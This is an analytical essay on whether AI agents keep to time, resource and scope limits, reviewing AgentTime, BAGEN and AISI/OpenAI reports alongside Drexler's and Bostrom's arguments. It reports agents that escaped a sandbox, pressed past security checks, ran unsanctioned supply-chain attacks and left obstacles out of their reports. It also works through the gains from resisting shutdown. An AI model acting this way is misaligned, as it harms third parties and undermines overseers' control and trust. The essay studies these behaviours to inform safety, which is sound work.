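In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether agents work for the amount of time they are given. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, computer use and AI research. They added an instruction to each task to work on it "for a full" number of minutes or hours and do as well as possible in that period. Three agents each attempted every task three times from scratch, with a different requested time for each attempt. The requested times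 for a task usually increased by a factor of four, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and ranged from about a minute to 60 hours across all the tasks.

The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits. The agents could check a clock, but nothing stopped them at the requested time. A hidden cutoff ended a run only at twice the longest time requested for that task, and 41 runs reached it. Keeping to the requested time was therefore left almost entirely to the agents. The table covers all 1,991 runs in the analysis and counts a run as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

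| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

The last column comes from comparing runs of the same task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted running time as proportional to the requested time raised to the power β, which would be 1 for an agent that followed requests perfectly and 0 for one that ignored them. β was 0.90 for Astra, 0.58 for Sol and 0.24 for Fable. For Fable, the fit implies that requesting 16 times as long makes a run only about 1.9 times as long (16^0.24 ≈ 1.9). Comparing different tasks would have made Fable look more responsive than it was, because the researchers requested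 longer times for harder tasks, which take longer anyway.

Fable ran over time on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. In one run, it had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question but reasoned for ten minutes before checking the clock and answered after 15 minutes.

A harness can enforce a deadline, but how well an agent observes an unenforced one seems to depend mostly on the model. When the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on a smaller set of tasks, switching harness changed β by about 0.15, while the gap between the models stayed at about 0.7.

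AgentTime's instruction set a target time rather than a maximum, so finishing an hour-long request in 20 minutes counts as a miss, although a client who allowed up to an hour would be glad to get a finished result that soon. Late runs matter more for a bounded service, and even Astra was late in about a third of its runs. Most of these overruns were small, with the late runs taking a median of about 1.15 times the requested time.

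### Tasks with and without a natural end

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time it was given. The exception was open-ended work, such as building a large program or optimising a solution, where there is always something left to improve. On the five open-ended benchmarks, its β was 0.77, so a request for 16 times as much time made it run about 8.5 times as long. On the other 13, β was 0.16, and the same request made it run only about 1.6 times as long.

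When a task has a natural end, the limit on the result largely determines when Fable stops, and a time limit adds little. The time limit has much more influence when the task doesn't indicate when to stop. This supports Drexler's view that many tasks have their own bounds, but also means that keeping to a given limit matters most where those bounds are missing.

However, Fable did not run on indefinitely when a task was unfinished. When asked to spend 10, 40 and 150 minutes on one optimisation problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes respectively. In each case it had more than half the time left and could have kept improving its solution.

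Astra kept to the requested time more closely but did not always spend it on new work. In 74 of 158 runs with transcripts the researchers could classify, it re-checked earlier work, and in 14 it explicitly went to sleep after appearing to finish. More time also seldom helped. For nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent got the same score on its longest request as on its shortest, though the longest was typically 16 times as long. A customer who pays for a full hour of an agent's work can therefore get a lot of waiting and checking.

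Obeying a time limit was a separate skill from judging time. Astra's forecasts of how long a task would take were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, and all three models' forecasts were usually too high. Sol's estimates of how long a finished run had taken were typically off by 7%, but they were typically off by a factor of more than five once the researchers removed the timestamps and other clues from the record. These models have no internal clock, so they can keep to a time limit only if the harness shows them the time.

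Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each agent once for each combination of task and requested time, with a single wording of the instruction. Only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so AgentTime provides little evidence about work that lasts for days. They also say that control over time could be misused, and they cite an investigation of agents, apparently from OpenAI's internal runs, that had tried to find out when their runs would end.

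### Budgets for tokens and tools

To stay within a budget and still deliver something, an agent also needs to know what resources a task will take. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded five models as they solved box-pushing puzzles, searched the web, repaired software and managed a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run and, after each step, asked the same model to estimate a range for the resources still needed. The model could also say that the task was no longer possible.

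In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates that were too low outnumbered estimates that were too high. On runs that ended in failure, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run. The errors in AgentTime went the other way, but its agents forecast how many minutes a whole task would take before starting it, rather than how many tokens they needed to finish.

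Agents' skill at a task correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with their skill at estimating the resources it would take. A more capable agent may therefore still be a poor judge of whether it can finish within budget. Under a hard cap, such an agent is likely to run out partway through without warning anyone. The models' judgments were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

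Agents given more resources do not necessarily use them. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) put a hard cap on how many searches and page visits an agent could make to answer a difficult question. With up to 100 of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches and one or two page visits on average, stopping because it had settled on an answer or given up. It answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. With a cap of 10, but with its remaining budget shown after every tool call, it answered 12.8% correctly.

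Liu and colleagues saw the unused budget as a problem to fix. It is mildly reassuring about boundedness, since an agent with ten times the resources didn't look for ways to spend them. But a question with one answer has a natural end, and these were 2025 models. The results are better evidence that agents manage a budget well when they can see it.

### Limits on scope

An overrun of a few minutes or dollars is usually easy to put right, but an action outside the assignment may affect people who never agreed to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model improved a method for training small language models. It had been told to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the public benchmark's instructions instead and posted them publicly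 on GitHub.

In doing so, it broke both an observed limit on where to publish and an enforced limit, the sandbox, which is a closed environment meant to block outside access. It took about an hour to get past the sandbox. Earlier models hadn't managed this and gave up on posting the results. In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and it continued after a security check blocked it. It openly told the user in its comments that it was getting around the check.

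Persistence weakens enforced limits too. If each attempt to get past a barrier has an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through. A barrier that seemed adequate for short runs may therefore be inadequate for long ones.

OpenAI paused access to the model and trained it to remember instructions better. It also added a monitor that examines a run as a whole, because each step could look acceptable when the sequence did not. The monitor can pause a session until the user reviews it, which adds some enforcement to a limit that otherwise depends on the model's compliance. In replays of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

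The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience in its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Across 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, all in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent took most of the 19 in a single sustained effort, which included approaching a real person outside the test. According to Scientific American, AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

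AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of a sandbox. The instructions named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but OpenAI notes that nobody told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet. AISI identifies this as a possible contributing cause. The limit the agents crossed was neither enforced nor fully stated, though a person would probably have inferred it. Long assignments inevitably leave many such limits unstated.

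AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later series of tests in which other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action had any real effect. AISI asked each model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and recorded whether it attacked anything outside the assignment. The filters that normally block this behaviour were off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

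When AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope, its rate fell substantially, though not to zero. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) reports that Astra had often recognised the scope of the task in its reasoning and gone beyond it anyway, so ambiguity was not the whole explanation. Astra also often asked for permission before an attack, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person had probably not written the reply. Asking for permission is therefore no safeguard when an agent works for hours with nobody there to answer.

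AISI mainly cautions that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, where OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers two newer models. OpenAI reports, in passages quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, which is a drawback for long assignments, where the report may be all that the user reads.

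In the cases that OpenAI and AISI describe, the agents mostly seem to have exceeded their scope while pursuing the task they were given. That makes them badly bounded services, but it does not show that they had the kind of open-ended goals Ngo expected.

### Length or capability

Neither longer work by agents nor greater model capability explains overruns of time limits well. In AgentTime, Sol ran late on 91% of the shortest requests but was on time for 64% of the longest. Fable and Sol had almost the same average score on the tasks, 55% and 56%, but Fable was on time in 4% of runs and Sol in 39%. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that control over running time may come from training that rewards following instructions about time.

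The results for scope look more like an effect of capability, because the rate of completed attacks in AISI's simulations rose with each successive model on the same kind of test. METR's finding that Sol cheated more often than earlier public models also suggests this. But completing an attack takes skill as well as a willingness to go outside the assignment, so AISI's figures for completed attacks would not include a weaker model that tried and failed. AISI also reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often overall, so skill at completing attacks probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

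OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. Financial Express reports that Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Programming may prompt less misbehaviour than a test in which the model is assigned to attack things. The warnings may also have missed more of Astra's behaviour, since OpenAI found that Astra could control its visible reasoning much better than Sol. The safest reading is that a more capable model can do more damage when it leaves its scope, but doesn't necessarily leave it more often.

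The most direct evidence that longer runs make agents less likely to keep to their limits is OpenAI's observation that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. OpenAI gives no figures, and it found that training reduced the problem. Its account of the persistent model cannot separate the effect of run length from that of capability, because that model was both more capable than its predecessors and built to run for longer.

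A better test would give one model the same kind of assignment at several lengths, with the same stated scope, and measure violations per action. If that rate stayed constant, longer runs would contain more violations only because they contain more actions, as in the q^n calculation. If the rate rose with length, an agent would become less bounded as it worked, and seeing it keep to a limit in the first hour would be weak evidence that it would still do so in the fortieth.

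## When a task with an end date still rewards gathering resources

How reliably an agent obeys its limits matters less if it has nothing to gain by exceeding them, and Drexler argues that this is normally the case on a bounded task. He was replying to Nick Bostrom, who argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that very intelligent agents with quite different final goals would probably share many instrumental subgoals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental subgoal because it helps with many other goals.

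Bostrom discusses five of these subgoals and attaches conditions to them:

| Subgoal | Why it helps | When it may not be worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can do more for its goal | The goal does not extend into the future |
| Keeping its final goals unchanged | An agent that keeps its goal will go on working for it | A change of goal would make others trust the agent |
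| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent has reliable expert advice, or the improvement costs too much |
| Better technology | The same inputs produce more | Obtaining and learning the technology costs more than it returns |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any goal | The agent has no cheap way to obtain or use them |

Drexler focuses on the condition that final goals concern the future, which a translation system's goal does not meet. He writes that on bounded tasks in general, pursuing longer-term instrumental subgoals "would offer no net benefit" and would waste resources. Developers who optimise a system for its task can therefore train away such actions and the planning behind them. He also uses another of Bostrom's theses, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, to argue that a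 superintelligent system can have a bounded goal.

Drexler expects the five subgoals to persist in the world. Competition makes companies improve their technology, security software protects other programs, and services that people value attract more machines. He calls these tendencies tropisms, like a plant's growth towards light. He notes that the global economy already shows all five, though no single agent plans it.

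The argument is convincing for translating a single sentence. But "longer-term" is relative to the task, and a year-long job leaves time for subgoals that take months. Several of Bostrom's conditions depend on whether a subgoal's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so the length of the task should affect which subgoals are worth pursuing.

### How long a task must be before preparation pays

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and comes from neither author, shows how. Suppose an agent has W hours of work left at its present speed. It could first spend c hours on a preparatory step, such as building a tool or obtaining another computer, that makes it faster by a fraction g. The rest of the work would then take W/(1 + g) hours. The step saves time only if

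c + W/(1 + g) < W, which means W > c(1 + g)/g

The examples below use invented costs and gains:

| Preparatory step | Cost | Gain in speed | Remaining work needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short script | 10 minutes | 5% | 3.5 hours |
| Build a better tool | 2 hours | 10% | 22 hours |
| Obtain and set up more computers | 40 hours | 25% | 200 hours |
| Train a specialised model | 500 hours | 100% | 1,000 hours |

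On a 16-hour task, only the script is worth writing. The tool is also worthwhile on a task lasting a working month of 167 hours, and all four steps are worthwhile on a job of several thousand hours. Each step becomes worthwhile at a different task length, and adding more kinds of preparation to the table would narrow the gaps between these lengths.

The incentive also grows gradually. At 23 hours of remaining work, the two-hour tool saves about five minutes, so an agent has hardly any reason to build it. At 220 hours, it saves 18 hours.

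Each step also makes the next one slightly less attractive, because it leaves less time to save. Once the extra computers have made the agent 25% faster, building the tool saves time overall only if the job was originally longer than 27.5 hours. Cognitive enhancement can be an exception. If a step also makes the agent 25% faster at building tools, the break-even point returns to 22 hours.

Much of this preparation is harmless and welcome. Sumner and Claude spent three hours on a guide before porting Bun, and they made up that time if the guide made the next 11 days' work a little over 1% faster. An instrumental subgoal is dangerous only if the agent takes something it shouldn't have or makes itself harder to stop.

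Self-preservation needs a different calculation because it protects the work from interruption rather than speeding it up. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each hour that someone shuts the agent down. The chance of a shutdown before the work is finished is then about 1% for a 10-hour task, 10% for a 100-hour task and 63% for a 1,000-hour task. An agent that cares only about finishing would raise its chance of success by roughly that much if it prevented a shutdown. An agent that treats an order to stop as a proper end to the task would gain nothing by preventing one, however long the task.

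### What deadlines, charges and approval change

The calculation counts only time saved within the current task, as Drexler's definition requires. This can delay the client's work overall. Suppose an agent does ten 100-hour jobs in a row. The 40-hour step takes more time than it saves on any single job, so an agent concerned only with the current job would always skip it and finish the series in 1,000 hours. An agent that took the step at the start would finish in 840.

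Drexler has an answer to this, since he treats developing a service and providing it as separate tasks. The client can commission the 40-hour improvement as a separate project, so the agent doing the daily work never has to plan past its current job. That works as long as somebody notices which improvements are worth making. Otherwise, the lost 160 hours remain a reason to let the agent take future jobs into account.

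An agent with a standing mandate, an assignment with no end date, may count all its future work. W then has no limit, and any lasting gain in speed eventually makes up for the effort of achieving it. Making the agent impatient, so that it values later results less, may not restore a limit. Bostrom mentions that a high enough discount rate can discourage investment in technology, but he also shows that steady discounting need not end an agent's expansion, because the costs of future expansion shrink in present value along with the benefits.

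Suppose the value of a result halves with every 100 hours of delay. The 40-hour step is then not worthwhile, because the delay reduces the value of all later work by about 24%, more than the extra speed makes up for. The two-hour tool is worthwhile, because its delay reduces that value by only 1.4%. Another two-hour tool with the same gain would be just as worthwhile a week later, and so would every such tool after it. The agent therefore never finishes gathering tools, even though delay reduces the value of its results, whereas an agent with a deadline has less reason to prepare as the deadline approaches.

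Penalizing preparation raises every break-even point. If an hour of gathering resources counts ten times as much as an hour of work, a task must involve 220 hours of work to justify the two-hour tool. Break-even points fall when other people bear the burden instead of the agent. Suppose the agent finds a password to somebody else's computer, and logging in would take a minute and double its speed. Logging in would save time on any task with more than two minutes of work left.

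Drexler's claim that such subgoals waste resources is therefore strongest for slow, expensive preparation and much weaker for a quick theft, where the wasted resources belong to the computer's owner. Shortening the task hardly helps in that case. Withholding access helps, and so does penalizing the agent for harm it does to others, as Drexler proposes elsewhere in his report.

A client can also require approval for any large preparatory step. Someone who asked for a 150-hour job should notice a request to spend 40 hours acquiring computers. But requiring approval helps only if a person is available to give it, as AISI's simulations with Astra showed.

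This argument concerns what an agent would have reason to do, which may differ from what it does. In his 2025 essay, Drexler stresses that Bostrom's thesis applies to systems that act on final goals and don't merely reason about them. He complains that many discussions drop this condition and apply the thesis to anything sufficiently intelligent. A language model might gather resources that aren't worth gathering, because it has learned the habit from human examples, or ignore ones that are.

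### When only certainty counts

So far the agent has wanted to finish sooner, but an agent that wants to be as sure as possible of succeeding may have a use for unlimited resources even on a tiny task. One example is Minsky's chess system, as Drexler describes it. The subject is narrow, but the goal is to play the best possible game, and more computing power could always find a slightly better move. A tournament clock would limit how long the system could think, but not how many machines it could use.

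Bostrom shows that an agent can have reason to keep acquiring resources even if its goal isn't to maximize anything. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that all meet the specification, then test again to be doubly sure. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but if testing has no downside and no other action has a higher expected value, the agent will keep testing and acquiring resources to do so. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter from Bostrom's later book, makes the same argument with ten paperclips and calls the outcome "infrastructure profusion".

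Some invented numbers show how much depends on the cost. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt that it has succeeded, and each test halves the remaining doubt. The nth test then raises its chance of success by

0.01/2^n

This never reaches zero, so an agent with no penalty for testing never stops. If each test carries a penalty equal to a one-in-a-million chance of success, the agent runs 13 tests, because the 14th isn't worth the penalty. If the penalty is a thousand times smaller, it runs 23. In this example, even a very small penalty ends the testing, and its size doesn't have to be set precisely.

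A deadline also ends the testing, but it doesn't limit the resources the agent uses before then. A thousand copies of an agent running for ten minutes use about as much computing as one copy running for a week. A limit on total effort applies equally to both, while a ten-minute deadline rules out only the single copy.

Limiting the goal in space has the same weakness. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. He argues that it would still have reason to collect resources from elsewhere, to compute better ways of using the planet and to build stronger defences around it. He assumes that collecting them takes little effort and that the agent has plenty of time, so a deadline would help here.

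An agent that ignores everything after its deadline also ignores any harm it causes after that point. If it has to fill a water tank by one o'clock, it has no reason to avoid a method that floods the building at two. This is why Drexler's penalty for side effects matters even on short tasks.

Drexler's conclusion therefore holds when resources and side effects count against the agent's score, but an end date alone is not enough to support it. Bostrom's tester is an idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score, and today's agents don't seem to work that way. In AgentTime, Fable often stopped when it could still have improved its work, and when Astra kept re-checking its work, it had been told to fill the time.

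### Attempts to define a limited task

Researchers tried to specify a properly limited task well before language-model agents existed. Much of this work appeared on Arbital, an online reference site about AI alignment. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes an AGI that carries out short-term goals its users choose, in contrast to what Bostrom calls a sovereign, a self-directed, long-term planner. Each task is meant to be achievable once and for all, within a limited space and time and with limited effort.

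The limit on effort is the hardest to write into a goal. In Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose he had told it to finish by one o'clock and gave it a score of 1 for a full cauldron and 0 otherwise. The goal now concerns one cauldron and has a deadline and a maximum score. But the broomstick can't be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera or memory might be faulty. Another bucket makes success slightly more likely, so it keeps pouring until one o'clock.

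Yudkowsky writes in *Limited AGI* that an AI with a limited task may need only limited powers, which should make it safer. But becoming more effective is useful in so many places that designers would have to prevent it nearly everywhere. For example, a broomstick with a well-limited goal might contain a component that tries to use memory as efficiently as possible, a goal it can never complete. Designers would therefore have to limit the AI's parts as well as its overall goal.

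One remedy is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. The broomstick could accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. It would no longer need another bucket once it was 95% sure. However, the rule sets no maximum, so it allows extreme plans as well as moderate ones. Flooding the workshop gives an even better chance of a full cauldron, so that plan is acceptable too. So is building a second machine that maximises the chance of success, as long as it fills the cauldron.

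Mild optimisation is the attempt to make an AI stop once it has done its task well enough. A mild optimiser asked to paint one car pink would paint the car and stop, without looking for ways to become ever more certain that the car was painted. One proposed design, the quantilizer, starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a human contractor might try, ranks them by expected result, and picks one at random from, say, the best 1%. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous one is at most one in ten thousand, because choosing only from the best 1% makes any plan at most 100 times more likely to be picked.

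That guarantee weakens over a long task. If the agent makes a thousand such choices, the chance of at least one disaster can be as high as 10%. It could instead make a single choice among plans for the whole task, but ordinary plans for a very difficult task seldom work. If only one in ten thousand would succeed, a random pick from the best 1% succeeds at most 1% of the time. The design is safest on tasks that ordinary methods already handle fairly well, which often excludes long, difficult ones.

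Delegation is a problem for mild optimisation in general. An agent that avoids hard work might find that the easiest way to finish is to create another system that works as hard as it can. The agent would still seem mild if only its own effort were measured. With today's harnesses, it could do this by starting fifty sub-agents without passing on the instruction to stop when the result is good enough. A limit on effort has to count the work of everything the agent sets in motion, including work that continues after the agent stops.

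## Where a line between services and open-ended agents could be drawn

Gradual changes in time horizons, success rates and the payoff from preparation do not show that bounded services and open-ended agents differ only in degree, because a gradual change can still cross a line. For example, as the rate at which a task list refills itself rises, the expected total number of tasks can go from finite to infinite.

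A blurred line can also separate clear cases. Philosophers discuss this as the sorites paradox, or the paradox of the heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, it seems to come from vague terms such as "heap", "bald" and "tall". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and it seems that adding a single grain can never turn something into a heap. Repeating that step for two grains, three grains and so on leads to the absurd conclusion that no number of grains makes a heap.

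An argument about tasks can take the same form. A one-minute task is bounded, and one more minute never turns a bounded task into open-ended work, so a task of any length is bounded. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out that such arguments come in pairs, one adding and the other subtracting. A critic of CAIS could start with an agent that has spent ten years on a vague assignment, call its work open-ended, and subtract a minute at a time until a one-minute translation counts as open-ended too. The same kind of small step leads to opposite conclusions, so it can't settle the question, but people can still tell a heap from a grain without knowing which grain makes the difference.

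If "bounded" only means that the work ends at some time, the line is sharp, because adding or removing single minutes never turns a finite task into an endless one, or the reverse. But this definition is so broad that a thousand-year project would count as bounded. Drexler's standard of no undue cost or delay would rule out most thousand-year projects, but "undue" is as vague as "heap".

Services and open-ended agents could differ in one of three ways. They could sit at different points on a single scale, such as task length. They could differ on several scales, with a system able to score high on one and low on another. Or they could differ both on several scales and in some yes-or-no features, such as whether anything will stop the work if nobody intervenes. Task length alone looks unlikely to separate them, since it would make a year-long search for one proof more agent-like than a ten-minute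 program that will do anything to make money.

### What graded accounts of autonomy imply

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the car industry's levels of driving automation as evidence that such scales can support regulation.

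Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales, each running from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without outside direction, and efficacy is how much it can change its environment, with more weight on physical environments than simulated ones. Goal complexity covers how many subgoals it can manage, and generality how many kinds of task it can do. They rated four systems:

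| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The order of the systems in these ratings depends on the scale. The car is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general. It also has the highest autonomy rating in the table, although each trip is a bounded task that ends at the passenger's destination. The ratings suggest that none of the scales measures boundedness directly.

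The top level of goal complexity comes closest to marking a line between services and open-ended agents. Levels up to 4 describe how many subgoals an agent can handle and how well it can balance and order them. At level 5, the agent can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague objectives. Current agents routinely interpret vague requests, but generating goals differs in kind from handling more subgoals because the work then originates with the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks an agent completes, compared with the time people need. That estimate would miss this difference, because a 1,000-hour project is equally long whether a client assigned it or the agent thought of it.

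In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user operates the agent and does the long-term planning. At the middle levels, the user collaborates with the agent, advises it, or only approves certain actions. At the highest level, the user can only watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off. They treat the level as a design decision, so developers can offer the same model at any level.

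The paper illustrates all five levels with the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. Even the fully autonomous agent finishes once it has polished the report. The paper also describes an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision but has only a calculator. This agent is highly autonomous but can do very little. The levels therefore indicate who steers the work, but not whether it ends or how far its effects can reach.

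Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator first runs the agent without a user, then adds more and more user involvement until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least involvement needed determines the level. This would reveal an agent that always stops for approval, but it partly measures skill, because an agent that keeps failing on its own would get a low level even if its developers let it act freely. The "user" can also be another AI, so a system could rank as closely supervised with no person involved.

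Newer work still divides autonomy into levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels based on four dimensions of authority, and describes authority as moving gradually from people to AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, repeats a 2025 judgment that no fully autonomous agent is yet operating. If the line were drawn at full autonomy, no current system would have crossed it. An assistant with no end date would be on the same side as a translator simply because its user can still give it instructions.

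### Barnett's revision of CAIS

The underlying model's capabilities no longer distinguish services from general agents, as Matthew Barnett explains in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). He had understood Drexler's CAIS as a world in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Instead, companies now train a foundation model on very broad data and adapt it cheaply to particular tasks.

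Barnett uses invented prices to compare automating tasks one at a time with adapting a general model. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies would automate the economy slowly. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the same ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion. In that case, almost nothing gets automated until someone has paid for the general model, and then a great deal does. Barnett still thinks generality is continuous, with GPT-4 more general than GPT-3 and GPT-3 more general than GPT-2. A smooth increase in ability can therefore have fairly sudden effects.

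He keeps much of Drexler's account, including specialisation, because smaller models cost less to run. How specialised a system is would depend on its job. A translator could be small, while an AI doing a chief executive's work might benefit from being more general than any person. But both could be built from the same foundation model and inherit its faults. A line based on what that model can do would not separate them, so a useful line has to be based on how people deploy a model and what they ask it to do.

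In the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett called GPT-4 "just a bounded service" because it did not plot with its copies to achieve long-term goals. A critic replied that there was a spectrum ending in a single monolithic agent, and that GPT-4 was already closer to that end than a reader of Drexler would have expected, because its copies shared values and memories and had no internal factions. But the unity of a collection of AIs is another scale, and it doesn't settle whether they are bounded, since a thousand identical copies can each translate one page and stop.

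### Three tests

A useful line should let someone outside the system tell which side a case is on. Dividing one long task into many short ones should not, on its own, change which side that is. The line should also reflect the risk that the limits were supposed to remove, that a system has something to gain from resources, influence or its own survival beyond what its task needs.

A commenter on Barnett's post recommended breaking work into the smallest possible subtasks and erasing the model's input after each one. If nothing carries over between subtasks, the agent cannot pursue a plan across them, which would justify classifying it differently. But if the agent saves notes and continues from them, dividing the task changes only how the work appears in the log.

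### Hours and end conditions

The simplest line to state is a number of hours, so a regulator could declare that any system given more than 40 hours of work at a time is no longer a service. Running time is easy to log, though measuring how long a person would take to do the same work is expensive. But five eight-hour tasks would each fall under the limit, and so would each ten-minute run of an assistant that is restarted indefinitely. The limit would also miss an agent that tries to make as much money as possible but works quickly. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts services with agents that carry out open-ended goals "over an unbounded period of time", and no finite number of hours can mark where unbounded time begins.

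An end condition is a better way to draw the line. Xu and colleagues would count even a submitted form as ongoing work until somebody approves it, but for Drexler's contrast it is more useful to ask whether the work will stop if nobody does anything further. A three-month duty to monitor a service will stop, unless the contract renews automatically.

Someone who can read the assignment and the harness settings can usually tell whether an AI system's work has an end, but they have to check that the stopping rule can actually take effect. Splitting the work into shorter runs doesn't change the answer as long as they consider the whole chain of runs, because a schedule that restarts a ten-minute run forever has no end.

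An end condition is only a partly reliable guide to risk. An agent that has one can still take resources before it finishes, and a daily reminder with no tools is harmless even without an end condition. Whether a system has an end condition is still important to know, but the condition can't replace limits on scope and resources.

### Who chooses the next task

A line could also depend on whether a person or the agent decides what to do next. Drexler's report distinguishes tactical execution from strategic decisions. In fast tactical work, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, he expects competition to push people to give AI direct control, because waiting for a human can mean losing. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and more ambiguous criteria, and he argues that people can use the AI's ability in making them without giving up the choice: "If AI systems can make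 excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options."

Drexler gives the example of US nuclear strategy, which people have planned and revised over decades even though it provides for an immediate response. A leader in a hurry could scan a list of good options and make a gut choice. Drexler therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, and thinks they can do so without necessarily becoming less competitive.

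In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo was less confident. He saw no reason for a company to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy that one AI proposes or on the way another carries it out. The separate systems might then merge into one that makes the decisions and has an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value. He reported that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous.

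If people delegate longer tasks, strategic choices can also pass to an agent while the executive stays in place. A company developing a drug might delegate one laboratory analysis at a time, with a person deciding after each result whether to drop a compound. If it instead delegates the whole two-year programme, the agent makes that decision as a step within the task, though the stakes are as high and the criteria as ambiguous as before. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe planning in layers, with broad goals at the strategic level, intermediate subgoals at the tactical level and sequences of actions below them. A longer task can move the decision to drop a compound down a layer.

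The company could instruct the agent to hand such choices back, but this takes time. Suppose an agent does a month of human work (167 hours) in 33 hours, and reaches a strategic choice after every 20 hours of human work. If it stops eight times and each answer takes an eight-hour working day, the agent spends 64 hours waiting, nearly twice as long as it spends working. Drexler's point that strategy leaves time for deliberation is convincing for the decision to start the programme, but weaker for decisions made during it, because those delays add up.

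He allows that a strategy approved by people could give AI great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances. That would avoid some of the waiting, but only by giving the agent those choices in advance. Someone would still have to decide which circumstances are extraordinary. Feng and colleagues leave a similar problem open when they ask where the boundary lies between long-term and short-term planning.

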